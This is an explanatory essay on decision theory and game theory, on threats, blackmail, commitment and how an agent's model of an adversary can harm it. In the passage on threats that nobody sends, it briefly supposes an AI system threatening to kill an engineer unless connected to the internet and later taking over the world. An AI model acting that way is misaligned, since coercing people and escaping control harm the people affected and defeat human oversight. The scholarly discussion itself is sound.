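# How Modelling a Hypothetical Adversary Can Harm the Agent Who Models It

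## What it means for a model of an adversary to be a weakness

Decision theory and game theory study how an agent (a person, a firm, a program) should choose when the result depends partly on things outside its control, including other agents' choices. Most work in both fields treats the ability to model an opponent as an asset. A smaller literature, scattered across philosophy, economics, computer security and AI research, studies cases where an agent that thinks about a blackmailer, a predictor or an attacker ends up worse off than an agent that never does. The opponent is often a hypothetical adversary, meaning one that the agent includes in its reasoning without evidence that this particular opponent exists or has acted.

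Suppose a second-hand piano is for sale by sealed bid, and the seller will accept the highest bid of $300 or more. A buyer who values the piano at $1,000 imagines a dealer who would offer $800, so she bids $810. No dealer enters, and she pays $510 more than she had to because of a rival she only imagined.

### A test for weakness

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its current goal, or a class like "aggressive". A hypothetical adversary has no such history, so the prediction depends almost entirely on what the modeller assumed beforehand. Such assumptions can harm the modeller even when both sides know the rules. Chess programs traditionally planned against a flawless opponent,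 and researchers found that a program could do better against real players by exploiting their limitations.

A model of an adversary is a weakness if using it makes an agent do worse on average than it would without the model. The test is to compare two agents that have the same goals, resources and other beliefs and face the same range of situations, but only one of which has and uses the model.

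Whether the piano buyer's model of the dealer is a weakness depends on her average gain across sales. Suppose a dealer who bids $800 attends some fraction of sales. A buyer who always bids $810 gains $190 every time. A buyer who never thinks about dealers bids $300 and gains $700, but only when no dealer comes. If dealers attend nine sales in ten, the unsuspecting buyer averages $70, so thinking about dealers would gain her $120 a sale. If they attend one sale in ten, she averages $630, and thinking about them would cost her $440 a sale. The two buyers break even when dealers attend about 73% of sales. Where dealers attend nine sales in ten, the $510 that the cautious buyer overpays when no dealer comes is therefore justified, much like a fire insurance premium in a year without a fire.

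Losing to a real opponent is also different from being harmed by one's model of that opponent. A chess player who loses to a stronger one has usually modelled that opponent badly, but she would lose faster without the model.

This weakness is harder to distinguish from ordinary false belief. If a misprint in the catalogue had put the seller's minimum at $810, the buyer would have lost the same $510, and a correction would have saved her. Some models of adversaries do harm although everything in them is true, so no correction of fact would help. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) deals only with harm from true information. Other models are false but persist for a reason peculiar to adversaries. A clever enemy would hide, so failing to find one is weaker evidence of absence than failing to find, say, a leak in the roof. The distinction is not sharp. A buyer who overestimates the number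 of dealers in town does worse than her unsuspecting twin, but a list of past sales would correct her, and her loss seems due only to her wrong estimate.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The standard measure of doing well on average is expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate it with a $1 bet on a horse called Red Rum that brings $1 profit if the horse wins. If the horse wins with probability p, the bet is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and declining is worth 0. An agent who maximises expected utility bets when p is above one half.

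Here the bet does not affect the race. Cases become contentious when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

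Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so agents who follow CDT take both, and they nearly always get $1,000.

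Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who learns that it will take only the opaque box should expect $990,000, while one who learns that it will take both should expect $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. David Lewis, a defender of CDT, called this reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news", because taking one box does not cause the money to be there.

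An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. If the predictor made its forecast by working through the agent's own procedure, one output determines both the forecast and the act, so the agent should take one box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the underlying idea, before the name FDT was in use, with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent treats the other program's move as fixed and defects. An agent that treats the two moves as one output cooperates, and gets 2 where the CDT agent gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody had a satisfactory formal account of what it means to suppose that an algorithm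 gives an output it does not in fact give.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. It behaves differently from CDT and EDT agents in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Once a CDT or EDT agent has looked, it prefers both boxes, because $1,001,000 beats $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 beats nothing if it is empty. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so an EDT agent does best to refuse to look. An updateless agent commits in advance to taking only the opaque box, whatever it sees, and almost always finds the million.

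### Good's theorem

Refusing a free and accurate look at the facts is strange, and a well-known theorem appears to rule it out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a lone agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

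The proof compares choosing now with observing first and choosing afterwards. Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results of the observation. An agent who chooses now must pick a single act to serve for all of them. An agent who waits can pick the best act for each result separately, and can always pick the same act every time if that really is best. In symbols, where P(Eₖ) is the probability of a result and EU(A | Eₖ) is the expected utility of act A after learning it:

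Σₖ P(Eₖ) · max EU(A | Eₖ) ≥ max Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(A | Eₖ)

Choosing the best action after each possible forecast gives an expected value at least as high as choosing one action in advance. Suppose Red Rum has an even chance of winning, so that the bet is worth nothing on average, and a tipster offers a free forecast. Half the time the tipster forecasts a win, and the agent raises the chance to 80%. The other half, the agent lowers it to 20%. The agent bets only after a favourable forecast, when the bet is worth 60 cents on average. Since this happens half the time, the forecast is worth 30 cents before the agent hears it.

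The theorem applies only if the observation takes no money or time and does not require the agent to give up another opportunity. The agent must also revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility, and making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of an act depends.

There is a disputed exception even for an agent who is alone. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions, where a glance at a hand pointing to 53 reveals only that it points somewhere from 52 to 54. Two of those three numbers are even although 53 is odd, and in the same way a glance always favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. Suppose someone is offered two 60-cent tickets, one that pays $1 if the number is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, they should buy neither, but after looking they will buy the one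 that loses. The example works only if people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, which some philosophers deny.

Another of Schwarz's cases uses a predictor and needs no such puzzle about perception. An agent may glance out of the window before choosing between a black box and a white one. If a reliable predictor expected her to glance, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If not, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't glance, she takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If she does, she concludes that the predictor expected it and takes the black box, which was worth 50 cents on average by her earlier probabilities. According to CDT, she should therefore not glance, although the weather has no bearing on the money.

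### When others respond to what one knows

Ordinary competition produces the same effect without any remarkable predictor. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives an old example from economics, in which two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and there are no production costs. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing, and the other firm, the leader, knows this, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9. The follower would benefit from committing in advance to ignore what it sees, but the commitment would not be credible, because once the leader has produced 6, the follower's best reply is to make 3.

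The game of Chicken more closely resembles a threat. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can see what the other has done, the game has several equilibria, meaning patterns of play in which neither driver gains by changing course alone. In the equilibrium where both drivers play the same way, each goes straight one time in ten and expects −0.1. If A can lock the steering wheel in full view of B, A can make a commitment, which restricts one's later choices in a way others can know about. B then gets −1 if she swerves and −10 if she goes straight, so she must swerve. Seeing A lock the wheel leaves her 0.9 worse off than she expected to be when neither could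 see the other, even though all her beliefs about A are correct.

If A knows that the other driver cannot see, A cannot make her swerve this way, because she will never learn about the lock. Bostrom extends this idea with a game theorist who puts on a blindfold. The other driver can tell that he can no longer swerve reliably at the last moment, and so yields. Bostrom calls the underlying danger a "commitment hazard", the risk that acquiring some information will weaken one's ability to commit credibly. The blindfold works only on an opponent who notices it and has not put one on as well. *The Commitment Races problem* is about the resulting rush to commit first.

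Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, raises a serious objection to the claim that information hurts. He points out that the usual examples compare equilibria of two different games. He argues that both situations should be placed inside one larger game, and shows that a player cannot then be worse off if only her own information improves. In Chicken, for example, if B can secretly see through her blindfold and A's beliefs are unchanged, her sight does her no harm, and it saves her from the crash if A happens to have locked the wheel. The harm came from A's knowledge that B could see. The comparison of two agents therefore has to specify whether others know of the model or can predict its use, because a model that is harmless when private may be a weakness when they can.

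The amount of information also matters. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies games in which one player can buy chances of learning the other's move. In one such game, a little information helps the buyer. When information becomes cheap enough, however, the other player switches to a safer strategy, which harms the buyer, who would then prefer to commit to ignoring the information.

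Simulations show that programs can learn to apply this kind of pressure. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), some learning programs played Chicken while accounting for how their opponents learn. One program, set to assume a faster-learning opponent than its rival assumed, went straight most of the time, which trained the rival to swerve almost always. Moving towards going straight unconditionally is a promising strategy because it leaves the opponent to yield or crash. The loser's modelling may not be the cause, however, since one program also learned always to swerve when two programs without this foresight played each other.

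### Four routes to harm

In Chicken and in the market with a leader, the agent is harmed because others know it foresees and responds to pressure, which gives them a reason to apply it. The clearest instance is a threat, a plan to harm someone unless they comply, which the threatener would not otherwise want to carry out. As Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, such a plan benefits the threatener only through the influence that anticipating it has on the other side.

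A second route to harm, capture of belief, doesn't require a responsive opponent. The agent gives the imagined adversary more weight than the evidence supports, or bases its choices on a tiny probability that the adversary exists because the imagined harm is so large. In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion counts as much as a certain loss of $10,000. A much-discussed possible example is fear of Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew of it and did not help create it.

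Third, an agent that expects hostility may mistake a harmless act for an attack and attack in return. Myerson describes a game in which two players each receive 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive, while a friendly player who meets aggression receives 0. A player who expects aggression does best by being aggressive, so the expectation can make itself come true, and each player then receives 20 instead of 50.

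The fourth route is defence, which can harm the agent more than an attack would, or harm it when no attack ever comes. Defence includes thinking, which uses up a bounded agent's limited time, memory and computing power. Albrecht and Stone note that learning to represent another agent even as a simple finite-state machine is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They add that when an agent tries to infer another's plan, the number of possible plans often grows exponentially.

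## Threats that work only on those who can foresee them

A threatener gains nothing from a threat that the target cannot anticipate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" has no effect on a child who is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspected that children sometimes know this. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is "too unintelligent to comprehend it", or one too weak to control the people he represents.

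A threat can also fail when the target understands it. Someone who wants false testimony cannot intimidate a witness in custody who cannot find out what to say, even if the witness guesses that the wrong testimony will bring punishment. Under a secret ballot, voters may hear a threat and even obey it, but they cannot prove how they voted. Punishment therefore cannot depend on the vote, so threatening voters is pointless. Schelling stresses that the secrecy must be compulsory, because a bully could otherwise insist on proof. He sees similar sense in a former English law that severely punished anyone who paid off pirates raiding the coast. The law gives pirates less reason to threaten people, because their victims dare not pay, though it looks cruel to those victims.

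Pretending not to understand sometimes works too. A motorist who plainly sees a policeman's signal and ignores it will probably get a ticket, because the policeman wants to protect his authority. A motorist who avoids looking may just seem stupid, and the policeman has little reason to stop directing traffic and chase him.

A threatener who wrongly thinks the message has arrived may carry out the threat, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore recommends that soldiers facing a riot make it obvious that no message is getting through, by avoiding eye contact, ignoring jeers and acting as if they cannot tell one rioter from another. His evidence is weak. He cites the Detroit race riot of 1943, which outside troops put down after the local police had failed, but troops differ from police in many ways besides being harder to intimidate.

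### Threats, offers and the baseline

An agent that wants to resist threats must be able to recognise them. This is difficult because threats and offers have the same structure. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that an extortionist and a victim are in a sense bargaining over what the victim will give up to be left alone, and both do better if they agree than if the extortionist carries out the threat. Schelling likewise remarks that every commercial offer is backed by the threat of "no sale".

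Extortion differs from ordinary trade because it leaves the victim worse off than some baseline. If a shopkeeper refuses to sell a piano for $200, the customer is no worse off than before she walked in. If a man threatens to smash a piano she already owns unless she pays him $200, she is worse off than if he had never turned up. Baumann defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than under a "default option" unless they hand something over. He suggests that the default might be whatever the threatener would do if simply pursuing his or her own interests, but calls the notion vague.

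The line between a threat and an offer is vague. Suppose a neighbour has cleared the snow from Bob's path every winter, and now says he will stop unless Bob pays him $50. Compared with previous winters, this looks like a threat, because Bob stands to lose something. But Baumann's suggested default is what a purely self-interested person would do. Such a neighbour would never have started clearing the snow, because it is tiring, so by this standard he is making an offer. Baumann gives a harder example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would not help by default, so the law technically extorts help from him, yet most people benefit from such laws and think them legitimate. Baumann suspects that people condemn extortion mainly because the practice leaves the average person worse off. That is a sensible way to judge a whole practice, but it doesn't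 much help someone who has just received a demand.

An agent that misjudges the baseline can confuse threats with trades. If it refuses all threats but treats every high price as one, it will lose good trades. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will pay anyone who calls his demand a fee. Paying an extortionist also gives others a reason to threaten the agent, whereas completing a trade gives them a reason to trade with it.

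### Alice's button

Baumann opens with a case in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

If Bob refuses, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing. In a one-off encounter she would rather not press it, so Bob may reasonably doubt that she will. If he thinks she will press it with probability c, refusing costs him $10,000c on average and paying costs $1,000. He should pay only if c is above 10%.

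Now suppose Alice can bind herself, perhaps by connecting the button to a timer that she cannot stop and that only Bob's payment will switch off. If Bob complies with probability p, her expected gain is

1,000p − 500(1 − p) = 1,500p − 500

This is positive only if p is above one third. If Bob cannot understand the threat, p is zero and she loses $500, so she leaves him alone if she knows this.

Bob can also raise the probability of compliance that Alice needs for her threat to be worthwhile. Baumann gives him a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it in revenge, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 in all, so she needs him to comply with probability above 5/7, or about 71%. But if she carries out the threat anyway, his revenge costs him another $1,000.

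So far Bob has been deciding what to do about a threat that has already arrived. He could instead choose a policy beforehand, when he does not know whether he will meet a threatener or what kind. Let r be the chance that he meets one who targets only people she predicts will pay. Let q be the chance that he meets one who threatens everybody and punishes every refusal. If both predict and behave exactly as described, and he never meets more than one of them, then a policy of paying costs him $1,000(r + q) on average. A policy of refusing costs $10,000q, because the selective threatener leaves him alone. Refusing is better if

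10,000q < 1,000(r + q), or r > 9q

| Chance of a selective threatener (r) | Chance of an indiscriminate one (q) | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | $210 | $100 |
| 9% | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 5% | 1% | $60 | $100 |

Refusal is therefore a good policy only where selective threateners are much more common than indiscriminate ones and are good at predicting who will pay. If a selective threatener mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, Bob's cost of refusing rises to $10,000(q + er), and refusing is better only if r(1 − 10e) is greater than 9q. With an error rate of 5%, selective threateners have to be more than 18 times as common as indiscriminate ones. At 10% or above, refusing is never better.

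If Bob could not understand threats at all, and everyone knew this, he would face exactly the same losses as the Bob who refuses to pay. Understanding threats is therefore a weakness for Bob only if it makes him pay and r is more than nine times q. If he understands threats and reliably refuses, he is as well protected as if he could not understand them, and he can still use what he knows, for example to hide his money.

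Whether real threateners are mostly selective is an empirical question, and some have reasons not to be. Baumann notes that a member of the mafia may gain respect by carrying out threats, which makes it worthwhile to punish people who were never going to pay. Refusing reliably is also hard. According to Baumann, the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and the United Kingdom kept to it. A kidnapper who knows this has little reason to believe that the other signatories will refuse to pay.

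### The argument for refusing after the threat has arrived

Most people would accept that deciding in advance to refuse threats can be wise. They disagree about whether to keep refusing when a threat has arrived anyway and paying would clearly cost less. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that a rational agent should keep refusing, at least when the blackmailer is a good enough predictor.

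In their example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the agent's behavior perfectly and does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

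A CDT agent that receives the blackmail letter sees that the program is already running. It will lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays. An EDT agent pays for the same reason. The blackmailer ran the program because she could foresee this. Both agents would have spent money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse.

An FDT agent asks what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. If its output on receiving the letter is to pay, the blackmailer will have predicted that and run the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If its output is to refuse, she will have predicted that and left the program alone. Refusing looks better, so the agent refuses even after receiving the letter, and a blackmailer who knows this never sends one.

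The argument holds even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so the FDT agent still refuses. It pays if the error rate is above 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the harm. In Alice and Bob's case, this threshold was 10%.

Soares and Fallenstein agree that a CDT agent worried about blackmail can often protect itself by binding itself in advance. They note that a CDT agent asked to design another agent for such a situation would design one that refuses. But they also describe a case in which a CDT agent turns down the chance to bind itself. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system and may release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays $100 million. The system can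 rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but the researcher must use the original code to predict what it will do.

The CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect a copy that the researcher already has. If she concludes from the copy that the agent will pay, she will release the virus, and a commitment to refuse would raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. So the agent declines to rewrite itself, and might even pay $49 million to avoid doing so. But the researcher can work through this reasoning too, so she releases the virus. An agent that treats its own choice and the copy's as a single output would rewrite itself to refuse, and she would have no reason to attack it.

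### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the advice to refuse blackmail "insane". He asks the reader to imagine having committed an indiscretion that would mean ruin if it came out. A blackmailer, who predicts people extremely well but not infallibly, will keep quiet for a single payment of $1, and nothing like this will ever happen again. An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) accepts ruin to save a dollar, because agents who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this agent has already been blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits that he cannot prove this from premises FDT's defenders would accept.

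Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the claim that FDT agents end up better off, and Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. If two people have both received the blackmail letter, the one who pays does far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the times they were not sent a letter. A commenter on his post argued that if the blackmailer cannot err, an FDT agent with a letter is a contradiction, and if she errs only rarely, such agents are too few to matter. The commenter drew on Soares's discussion of the idea in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Schwarz answered that his examples allow for error, and that average success across a population is the wrong test. He would compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

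Another reader pointed Schwarz to a reply by dxu, a member of the forum LessWrong. dxu argued that someone holding the letter cannot assume they are the real victim, because the blackmailer might only be imagining the scene to make her prediction. Schwarz rejected this, writing that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

He also doubts that resisting blackmail requires a new decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather see the blackmailer ruined than pay her, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. This is a strong point because people do have such feelings and others can often recognise them. But pride changes what the agent wants, and Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that an agent who cares only about the money should also refuse.

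The most technical objection is that FDT requires supposing that an algorithm gives an output it does not give, which is much like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a falsehood, so FDT needs a special way of reasoning about impossibilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply one. They list this as an open problem for their theory.

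A recent defence, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, tries to avoid impossible suppositions. An agent following this version looks for a match between its own behaviour and that of another process, such as a predictor's simulation of it. The agent acts on the match if it can establish that the match exists and would gain by acting on it. Otherwise it follows CDT. This version is easier to apply than the original theory in simple cases, but there is no general method for finding the matches.

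The same essay diagnoses the dispute well. Suppose an extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but loses out if the company refuses, because she has wasted effort and attracted the attention of the police. She therefore predicts the company's response before attacking. She almost never attacks a company with a firm policy of refusal, but on the rare occasion when she misjudges such a company, it loses its data. Critics of FDT focus on that rare loss, while its defenders consider the policy as a whole. According to the essay, the word "rational" does not settle who is right.

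The narrower question of whether foresight harms an agent is about how the agent does on average, so the policy is the right thing to evaluate. By that measure, refusing is often better. This gives no special support to FDT, however, because a proud CDT agent, or one that has committed itself to refusing in time, is equally safe. All of these agents are safe because blackmailers can tell in advance that they will refuse. If blackmailers can't tell, they will threaten the agent as they would someone who pays, and then punish it for refusing.

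### Evidential blackmail

There is a stranger way to take money from an agent that understands a message, and it involves no threat at all. Soares and Fallenstein devised it as a problem for EDT. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest, but greedy, finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter he asks for $1,000 and tells her that he has sent it because exactly one of these statements is true:

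- she has no termites, and she will pay him
- she has termites, and she will not pay him

The case is often called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. For simplicity, we assume the predictor never makes a mistake.

An EDT agent who receives the letter asks what each act would tell her. If she pays, the first statement on the list must be the true one, so she has no termites and loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she must have termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

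But paying does nothing about termites. They were in the house or not before the predictor wrote to her. What her disposition does affect is when she gets a letter:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| **She would refuse** | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

An agent who is willing to pay loses $1,000 whenever her house is sound and saves nothing when it is not. The predictor can seek out EDT agents with sound houses and collect $1,000 from each.

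Soares and Fallenstein's original version involves larger sums. An AI system that trades shares estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher asks it for $100 million in a letter of the same kind. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

A CDT agent refuses to pay because paying cannot affect whether there are termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but for a slightly different reason. It thinks the output of its procedure affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. The two agents would therefore disagree about what would have happened if they had paid after, in fact, receiving the letter and having termites. The CDT agent would say that it would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that the infallible predictor had made a mistake, while the FDT agent would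 say that the letter would never have come.

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail because the predictor did not put the termites there and does not offer to remove them. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when there are termites, so the letter if anything helps that agent by giving it a free warning.

As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an EDT agent can know that she is about to pay and still prefer paying, because once she has received the letter, refusing would indicate that she has termites. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own inclinations well already has any evidence her acts could give her. That may help in other cases, but it does not change her preference here. She would do better to settle on a policy before any letter came, when her choice would give her no evidence about the state of her house and refusing would be cheaper.

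Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that the case counts against EDT, but they prefer not to rely on such an unusual predictor. In their example, a prisoner's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. Over two rounds he sees coloured lights, and a red light is usually a sign that he will be tortured. Each time he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin, and then his captors erase his memory of the round. If he is the sort of person who pays, a red light may be due to an earlier payment, so seeing one is less alarming. An EDT agent pays for this reassurance, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the example assumes a disputed view of self-locating belief, which is belief about who one is or what time it is.

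### Threats that nobody sends

The predictor who writes about termites has to send a letter, but in acausal extortion the supposed threat reaches the victim only through the victim's own reasoning about the threatener. The fear of Roko's basilisk takes this form. Such a threat gives the victim a reason to comply only if the threatener predicts the victim's response, gains from compliance and is bound to punish refusal, and the victim can work out the demand.

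In ordinary blackmail, the threatener communicates with the victim and can wait for an answer. Here it sends no message, so it has to predict what the victim will do after thinking the matter through. The prediction must also depend on that thinking. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* includes a predictor who judges people only by their nationality. Nobody can influence such a prediction by deciding to comply, so a threatener that relied on one would give its victims no reason to comply.

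The threatener must also expect to gain enough from those who comply to make up for what it loses by punishing those who don't. Alice needed at least a one-in-three chance that Bob would pay. A threatener that expects its victims to refuse, or never to think of the threat, has no reason to adopt the plan.

Commitment is harder without communication. Punishing a victim after she has refused usually takes resources and achieves nothing. Alice could show Bob her timer, but here the victim can only infer that the threatener has bound itself. Baumann is doubtful even about a case where the threatener can speak. He imagines an AI system that threatens to kill an engineer if he refuses to connect it to the internet and it later takes over the world some other way. After taking over, it would no longer have any reason to kill him. Baumann adds that a threat for the distant future is especially hard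 to make credible, because the threatener cannot show resolve by carrying out a small part of it now.

The victim must also know what to do, much like Schelling's witness in custody. She may be convinced that somebody will punish the wrong choice without knowing which choice is wrong. To work it out, she needs a fairly detailed picture of the threatener's goals, and the threatener needs to expect that she will reach the right answer. If she can imagine several threateners who want incompatible things, obeying one may mean defying another.

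Even if each of these four conditions is plausible, all four together may be unlikely. Suppose Bob is certain that a silent threatener exists and wants $1,000 from him under threat of a $10,000 loss, but he gives each condition an even chance of holding given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is then one in sixteen, or about 6%, which is below the 10% at which paying would be worthwhile. A larger imagined harm would lower that threshold.

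Whether Bob would give in affects these chances. If he would reliably refuse, an accurate forecaster has nothing to gain by threatening him, so he only needs to worry about one that punishes people anyway. Someone who has never thought about the threatener is protected in the same way, because she cannot work out what it demands, and an accurate forecaster would know that.

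## Predicting the other side before choosing

A blackmailer has to predict how her victim will respond, and a victim with enough computing power could predict her as well. The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised a problem in which the ability to predict the other side costs an agent nearly a million dollars.

### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher's problem, usually called "agent simulates predictor", is a version of Newcomb's problem with the same boxes and sums, but the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail and knows only its general method of deciding and roughly how much computing power it has. The agent can run the predictor's entire calculation and learn its forecast.

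Suppose the agent works out the predictor's forecast before choosing. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes now brings $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, by reasoning that such an agent will work out the forecast, treat it as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that used the same method but couldn't work out the forecast would have taken one box and received $1 million.

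A CDT agent takes both boxes in any case, so the problem is awkward mainly for theories that recommend taking one, especially updateless decision theory (UDT). Looking into the box would not change a UDT agent's choice, but here the agent deduces the forecast, and standard versions of UDT let an agent use everything it can deduce.

Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), listed the problem among the open questions of decision theory. A reader asked why the agent could not just decline to predict the predictor. Slepnev answered that the challenge was to find a general theory that would do this by itself, and that existing formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

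His list includes a similar puzzle about bargaining. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligent players could presumably agree on $5 each. But a human playing against one of them can write $9, confident that the opponent will foresee this and settle for $1.

### The version with proofs

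Formal versions of the problem model reasoning as a search for proofs. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. It searches in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, for a proof that one of its choices yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It makes the first choice for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, considering only proofs up to a certain length. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA's theorems about numbers are true.

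The agent then loses the million in these steps:

- The predictor's search ends after finitely many steps, so PA can follow it to the end and prove what the forecast is.
- If the forecast fills the box, PA proves that A = 2 implies U = $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof and takes both boxes.
- If the forecast leaves the box empty, PA proves that A = 2 implies U = $1,000, and proves nothing better for either choice. The agent again takes both boxes.
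- ZFC has a short proof of everything above, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

If the two sides exchange methods, the predictor searches through the theorems of PA for as long as it needs, and the agent uses ZFC but stops at length N. The agent can no longer follow the predictor's search to its end, but it can prove that the forecast will match its choice, because ZFC proves that PA is sound and the agent's own calculation is short enough to verify in PA. So it proves that A = 1 implies U = $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box, winning a thousand times as much as the agent that could search further than its predictor.

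The agent's axioms changed too, so this isn't a clean test of computing power. The agent that used PA could not prove that the predictor's theory was consistent. It therefore could not rule out a mistaken forecast, and it was arguably right to take both boxes.

In a simpler variant, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and assumes that the agent will take both boxes if the program hasn't finished by then. The agent only has to take one box within that time. But if N is large and has no pattern, writing it down takes about log₂ N binary digits, and any proof about the game must contain it. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that searches through possible proofs in order of length needs more than N steps to find the right one, and by then the predictor has already assumed that it will take both boxes. If N is enormous but has a short description, such as a tall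 tower of powers of three, a carefully written agent that keeps track of its own running time can finish early enough.

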